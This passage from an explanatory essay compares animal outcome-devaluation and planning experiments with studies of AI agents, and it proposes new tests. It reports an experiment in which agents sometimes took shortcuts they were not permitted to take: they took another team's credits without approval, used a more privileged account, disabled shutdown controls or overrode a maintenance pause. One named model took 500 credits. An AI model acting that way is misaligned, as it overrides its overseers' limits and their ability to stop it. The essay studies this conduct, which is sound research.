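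In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) came closer to identifying causes because they varied what a shortcut was useful for. In one of their seven tasks, an agent has to keep a cloud service running with too small a budget. It can scale the service down and request more money, or it can take credits from another team without the required approval. In another task, the agent can run a job under a more privileged account than its own. Other shortcuts involve disabling shutdown controls or overriding a maintenance pause.

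Ten models did each task in eight versions, three times per version. They took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. How often the models took the shortcut also depended heavily on the version of the task.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
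|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |
| Rules about the shortcut vague, official route open | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful, official route open | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless, official route open | 1 |

Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference to the total. Whether they could finish the job without the shortcut mattered more. In 74 of the 83 clear cases reviewed, the agent had tried the official route first. One model, GLM-5.1, scaled the service down as far as it safely could, was still 500 credits short, and took them from another team. In the same position, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

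The last two rows of the table come closest to a test of outcome devaluation in these studies. An agent that simply takes whatever it is allowed to take should have used the useless shortcut about as often as the useful one. These agents almost never used the useless one, so usefulness clearly affected their choices.

But Adams and Dickinson spoiled a food that their rats had already learned to work for. The language models had no known history of reward for these shortcuts, and the useful and useless versions were separate tasks. Imitation could also explain the contrast, because people in stories and office emails take shortcuts that help them and ignore those that don't. Since every shortcut served the job the agent had been given, we can't tell from the experiment whether an agent would keep gathering credits once it had enough. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence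 of coherent strategic planning against users.

The differences between models are just as hard to interpret, because different mechanisms can produce the same rate. The two models that never took the shortcut may have had no habit of doing so, followed a learned rule against it, or predicted that they would be caught.

### Which animal tests have AI agents taken?

None of these studies ran a full devaluation test on an AI agent that had learned to gather a resource. Schulz and Scheuber describe how one might work, though they are interested in compulsive behaviour in people. The experimenter would train two identical copies of a language-model agent to earn rewards by responding to cues, one briefly and the other extensively. The experimenter would then make one reward worthless, either by telling the copies it no longer has value or by setting it to zero in a separate phase, and test both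 copies without feedback.

They also propose a control that no animal experiment could include, in which another copy of the agent gets no training, only a written account of the training the others received. If this copy behaves like the trained ones, their behaviour could have come from text about habits and rewards. Finally, the experimenter would silence the pathway that links the cue directly to the response, if one can be found. If the agent had kept working for the worthless reward out of habit, it should now stop.

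First trials are easier to arrange with AI systems than with animals. Bush and colleagues gave their Sokoban agent puzzles unlike those it had trained on, including some with extra boxes or with walls that appeared or disappeared, and it still formed sensible routes. A language model also starts each test run with no memory of the last one, but its training may have included something very similar. Outsiders can't rule that out for a commercial model, whereas the Cambridge researchers knew that their jays had never stored nuts in the breakfast rooms.

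No experiment seems to have tested whether these agents prepare for a need they do not currently have. None of them has an appetite that comes and goes, so none can act against its current appetite. An experimenter could build appetites into a game by making an agent's food and water run down separately, and let the agent learn in one part of the game that deserts have no water. The experimenter could then test whether the agent, having just drunk its fill, collects water before crossing its first desert.

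The studies also didn't test whether an agent that had learned to gather one resource would gather a new one as soon as it learned its use. Some of the shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* may have been new to the models, but nobody can tell without their training records. A small agent like the Sokoban player would be a better subject because its trainers know everything it has been rewarded for, and they could look inside it for a plan to collect the new resource before it had collected any.
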